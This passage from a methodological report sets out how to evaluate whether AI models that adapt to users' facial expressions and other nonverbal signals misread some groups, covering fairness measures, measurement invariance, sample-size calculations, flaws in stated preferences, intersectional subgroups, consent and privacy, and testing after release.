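Two weeks may be too short to show much benefit for someone with a weak signal. The result would accurately describe that person's first two weeks but not their first year. Researchers could plot satisfaction against the number of replies and follow some participants for longer.

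Recruiting large, varied samples is feasible, at least for stated preferences. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) compared 28 models using conversations from 23,404 people in 22 demographic groups. Age was the main source of disagreement about which models were best. Because groups can want different things, a difference between groups in the preferences an assistant infers isn't evidence of misreading. Evaluators have to check the inferences against each person's own choices.

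### Five measures

| Measure | Calculation | Problem it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Usable data | Sessions in which a channel yields usable data, divided by all sessions | Missing signals |
| Agreement | Share of a person's choices that the system infers correctly | Weak signals |
| Calibration by group | Difference between the system's confidence and its accuracy in each group | Overconfidence |
| Reversed readings | Share of people whose preferences the system infers wrongly more often than not | Reversed signals |
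| Service gap | Gain from adaptation in one group minus the gain in another | Unequal service |

The share of usable data is informative only if it includes the people the equipment failed to track. *See the Emotion* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies brain recordings paired with videos of faces. From one dataset, it kept only 14 people whose faces were clearly visible, so that software could locate facial landmarks at least 95% of the time. This made sense for the study's purpose, but an evaluation that selected people this way would show almost no missing signals.

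Calibration can look perfect on average and still be poor for one group. Suppose a system is 80% confident in each of a set of readings. It is right 82% of the time for a group that supplies nine-tenths of them, and 62% of the time for a second group that supplies the rest. Its overall accuracy is 80%, but it is overconfident by 18 percentage points about the second group.

One wrong reading doesn't show that a person's signals are reversed. If someone's reactions are unrelated to their preferences, the system will still get 5 or fewer of 20 two-option choices right about 2% of the time. Among 150 such people, about three would have scores that low by chance. If 20 people in a group of 150 had scores that low, most of the 20 would probably have reversed signals, but it would be harder to tell which ones. The test would also miss most people whose signals are only weakly reversed. If the system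 infers someone's preferences correctly 40% of the time, it would get 5 or fewer choices right in only about 13% of tests.

To calculate the service gap, researchers first need each group's gain over the assistant that does not adapt. These figures are invented:

| Users who got what they wanted | No adaptation | Explicit feedback | Nonverbal feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 76% | 82% |
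| Group B | 70% | 75% | 66% |

Nonverbal feedback improves service by 12 points for group A and worsens it by 4 for group B, a service gap of 16. With explicit feedback, the gap is 1. Evaluations should always report each group's gain alongside the gap, because gains of 20 and 4 would also differ by 16 without leaving either group worse off. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier measure that shows the difference, the smallest gain of any group. Here it is −4, and any negative value means that personalization has harmed at least one group.

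Suriyakumar and colleagues add a second test, which is whether each group does at least as well with its own personalization as with another group's. If an assistant interprets smiles on a different scale for each country, researchers could apply the American scale to some Japanese users. If those users got better service than Japanese users on the Japanese scale, the Japanese scale would be harming the people it was meant to help.

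### Does a smile measure the same thing in two groups?

A measurement is *invariant* if it measures the same thing in the same way across groups. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing AI systems, treats this as a condition for any valid comparison between populations. For smiles, a simple model is:

smile score = starting level + slope × liking + noise

If the starting level and the slope are the same in both groups, equal scores mean equal liking. If only the slope is the same, scores are comparable within one user but not between users from different groups. A different starting level is a shifted baseline, a slope near zero is a weak signal, and a negative slope is a reversed signal.

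*Differential item functioning* means that people who like a reply equally, but belong to different groups, differ in how likely they are to show a particular reaction. Suppose researchers look only at replies that users rated 8 out of 10:

| Reaction | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Smiles | 60% | 30% |
| Reads to the end | 50% | 80% |
| Average number of positive signs | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The totals match, so checking only the combined score would reveal no problem. But an assistant that used only the camera would detect half as many positive signs from group B as from group A, and one that used only scrolling would underestimate group A. To detect this, researchers can predict each reaction from stated liking, group membership and the product of the two. An effect of group membership suggests that the groups start at different levels, and an effect of the product suggests that the reaction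 changes with liking at a different rate in each group.

Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems*, applied tests of this kind to a survey that asked users of a dating platform, in Russian or English, how they felt about AI agents that chat with matches on a person's behalf. The seven questions were only partly invariant across the two languages. Women were less receptive than men, and the tests indicated that this was a real difference in attitude rather than in how the questions worked. An evaluation of an assistant similarly needs to distinguish users who are less satisfied from users who only look less satisfied.

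### How many people the study needs

Suppose the system infers 64% of choices correctly in one group and 58% in another. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of independent judgements needed in each group is then:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.64 × 0.36 + 0.58 × 0.42) / 0.06² ≈ 1,030

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. But 20 judgements from Ines are not independent, because if the system misreads her once, it will probably misread her again. The *intraclass correlation* measures this as the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. If it is 0.1 and each person makes m judgements, the number of people needed per group is:

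1,030 × (1 + (m − 1) × 0.1) / m

| Judgements per person | People per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,030 |
| 5 | 290 |
| 10 | 196 |
| 20 | 150 |
| 50 | 122 |
| 100 | 113 |

Asking each person for more than about 20 judgements helps very little. Even with unlimited judgements, the study would still need about 103 people per group. If the intraclass correlation were 0.2, it would need about 250 people making 20 judgements each. A pilot study should therefore estimate this correlation first.

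IFLLM was much too small for such a comparison. If its 695 pairs came equally from two groups of about 30 people, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more. But a few workers did most of the tasks, which would make the comparison even weaker.

The service gap requires a separate sample size calculation. If individual gains from adaptation have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 250 people per group.

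Researchers can also get false alarms by counting the same people many times. They often split a dataset into training and test sets at random, repeat this 20 times and treat the 20 results as separate evidence. The same people appear in many of the splits, so the results aren't independent. In Wang's simulations with no real effect, a standard test over the splits found one in 25% of datasets instead of the expected 5%. When Wang averaged each person's results first and tested over people, the rate was 3%. An evaluation of an assistant should also average each person's results before testing.

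Comparing many groups also creates false alarms. With six independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. Wang kept this chance at 5% with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which requires stronger evidence from the most striking results. Researchers should also name their main comparisons before they see the data.

### When the stated choice is wrong

These measures treat people's stated preferences as the truth, but stated preferences can be biased too. People in some cultures use the ends of a rating scale more readily than people in others. Someone with alexithymia may struggle to say how satisfied they feel, and someone with chronic fatigue may choose carelessly by the fifteenth pair they compare. If stated preferences are less reliable in one group, the system will appear to misread that group even when it doesn't.

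Suppose the system infers true preferences correctly 70% of the time in both groups. Group A's stated choices match their true preferences 95% of the time, but group B's match only 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the agreement between inferred and stated preferences is:

- Group A: 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 68%
- Group B: 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 62%

This produces a six-point difference, the same size as the one in the sample-size calculation, even though the system reads both groups equally well.

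Researchers can estimate how reliable the choices are by showing some pairs again a few days later. Group A would make the same choice about 90% of the time and group B 68%. Researchers can use these figures to recover the 70% for both groups. The correction works only for random errors. Someone who always picks the longer reply because rejecting it feels rude will be perfectly consistent, but their choices won't show what they want. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make their choices look more reliable than they are.

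| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between replies instead of scoring them | Different uses of a rating scale | Fatigue and politeness |
| Repeating pairs on another day | Random errors | Errors that people repeat |
| Setting tasks with a known goal | Doubt about what the person wanted | Differences from everyday use |
| Repeated real choices | Answers given to please the researcher | Habit and the effort of switching |

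In a repeated real choice, participants get what they choose. For example, they could pick the blue or the green assistant at the start of each session and then have to use it. Over 20 sessions, a steady preference for the assistant that doesn't adapt would be hard to dismiss as politeness. This method also doesn't require anyone to name a feeling, which should help people with alexithymia. It is probably the best main standard, although it measures preference for an assistant as a whole rather than for any single reply. Researchers would still need comparisons between pairs of replies to find out which reactions the system misread.

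The wording of the question also affects how often people choose a winner. Petrova and colleagues found that people declared a tie 65% of the time when comparing models on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time when naming an overall winner. A study that asked about trust would therefore need many more participants to collect the same number of clear choices. Sessions should be short, with breaks whenever participants want them, to limit fatigue. Researchers should also check for fatigue by comparing the consistency of early and late answers.

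Outside observers' judgements would be a worse standard than people's own. Georgiou and colleagues report that two annotators of AffectNet pictures agreed on the expression only 60.7% of the time, and they were only describing what they saw, not guessing what the person wanted. Explicit choices are also a flawed standard, but their flaws can be measured. If pairs, known goals and real choices all show the same gap, flaws in any one of them are unlikely to explain it.

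### Small and overlapping groups

People belong to several groups at once. Three age bands, four cultures, two neurotypes and the presence or absence of a disability make 48 combinations. With 150 people in each, the study would need 7,200 participants, and some combinations would be almost impossible to fill.

According to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), evaluators tend to leave very small groups out or merge them into a category such as "other". Merging blind people, people who stutter and people with Parkinson's disease into one disabled group would hide nearly all the differences of interest, since each condition affects different nonverbal cues. The paper proposes using a regression to estimate model performance for all the groups together, so that a small group's estimate also draws on data from related groups.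 In its tests, this was considerably more accurate than analysing each group separately, and it gave reliable estimates for some groups with fewer than 25 observations.

Borrowing data in this way can go wrong if a combination of traits has a different effect from the sum of its parts. Suriyakumar and colleagues constructed an example with 101 people, in which a model added one adjustment for sex and another for age. Total errors fell from 50 to 24, but all 24 were about young women, whom the simpler model had classified perfectly. An evaluation that simply adds the effects of sex and age could miss such a group for the same reason. Researchers should therefore report the raw results as well as the regression's estimates.

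Evaluations should also report how uncertain each result is. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for this kind of analysis, calculates confidence intervals and, for some measures, switches to a different method when a group has 50 or fewer cases, because the usual one is unreliable for groups that small. Cornelis and colleagues proved that some group effects cannot be tested when a study has too few people or too many personal attributes. An honest report would then say that the study could not determine whether the group was harmed, not that it found no harm.

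For very rare conditions, such as Moebius syndrome, researchers can study individuals. One person could make 100 choices over several weeks, enough to measure their agreement to within about 10 percentage points. The same person could also switch between assistants many times in random order. Such studies wouldn't show how common a problem is, but they could establish that it happens.

### Consent, privacy and disabled testers

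Participants need to know that the study records their faces, voices and movements. If researchers also explain which reactions matter, people may start to perform them. EMPATHIC told participants about the recording but did not ask them for expressions, which is a reasonable compromise as long as researchers explain the rest afterwards and let people delete their data. For someone with severe dementia, a representative may have to give consent, and the session should stop if the person seems distressed.

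Researchers can often ask about abilities instead of diagnoses. Answers to "Does anything affect how your face moves?" and "Do you use a screen reader?" are more useful for interpreting signals than the name of a condition, and they reveal less. Researchers should store the answers separately from the recordings and limit access to the few people who need to link them.

Keeping less data also helps. Chang and colleagues logged gaze positions but didn't record video. Before releasing their survey data, Leshchikova and colleagues removed contact details and written comments and replaced exact submission times with the week. Hu and colleagues turned videos into simple line drawings of the face, which removes skin texture and much of what identifies a person. But the drawings still show a one-sided smile, and the researchers acknowledge that they may encode differences between demographic groups.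 Publishing results for very small groups carries a similar risk, because readers might identify the only participant with a rare condition.

Researchers should pay disabled people to test the study and help design it before choosing its measures. A person who stutters may care much more about interruptions than about the length of replies. Testers can also spot steps that exclude people, such as calibration dots that a blind participant can't see. They need to try working software on their own faces and voices, because the autistic adults who liked a staged version of Microsoft's Expressiveness Mirror were much less happy with the real one.

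### Testing assistants after release

Developers can continue these checks after an assistant is on sale. They can measure what adaptation adds by turning it off for a small random share of users. They should ask users for their choices on a random sample of replies, including those where the system is confident. With a panel of volunteers who have described their age, culture and disabilities, developers could break down results by group and retest after each update. They should also record how many people cover the camera or leave.

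Even without demographic labels, developers can examine how agreement varies between users. If every user had a true agreement rate of 64% and made 20 choices, their observed rates would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. A wider spread would show that the system reads some people worse than others, but it would not identify who they are.

Reviewing documentation can't replace such tests. Autischer and colleagues found that technical testing exposed reliability problems that a document review could have missed. They improved their software enough to meet the checklist's criteria for reliability and fairness, but emphasize that meeting those criteria doesn't establish compliance with the EU's AI Act.

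An evaluator with no access to the model can still run the comparison of three assistants if users can turn adaptation off in the product. The evaluator can also test whether an assistant learns from faces at all by typing the same questions into two new accounts while playing recorded reactions through a virtual camera. The smiles follow long replies in one account and short replies in the other. If reply length typically has a standard deviation of 60 words, about 140 later replies per account are enough to detect a 20-word difference in average length. The evaluator can then repeat the test with recordings of people from different groups who consent to this use.

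A different test can isolate errors caused by appearance. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) describes a similar method for testing hate speech detection software, in which only the group mentioned in a sentence changes. With an assistant, the evaluator could transfer one set of facial movements to computer-generated faces of different ages and skin tones. If the assistant consistently responded differently to some faces, the cause would be its handling of appearance. The test would not detect errors that arise because some people move their faces differently from others.

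*UUBench* (2026) scores replies within a conversation from −3 to +3 on how well they address what a person's expression or sound conveys. A reply gets −3 if it treats agreement as final when the person's words and tone signalled a reservation. An outsider can apply this scale to any product that takes video or sound, but the person who made the expression should decide what it meant. Otherwise, the evaluation will repeat the misreadings it is meant to find.

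Outsiders need access to a company's records to measure calibration, because most products don't show a confidence level for their inferences. They also need those records to tell whether the company has added a user's reactions to the data that trains everyone's assistant.
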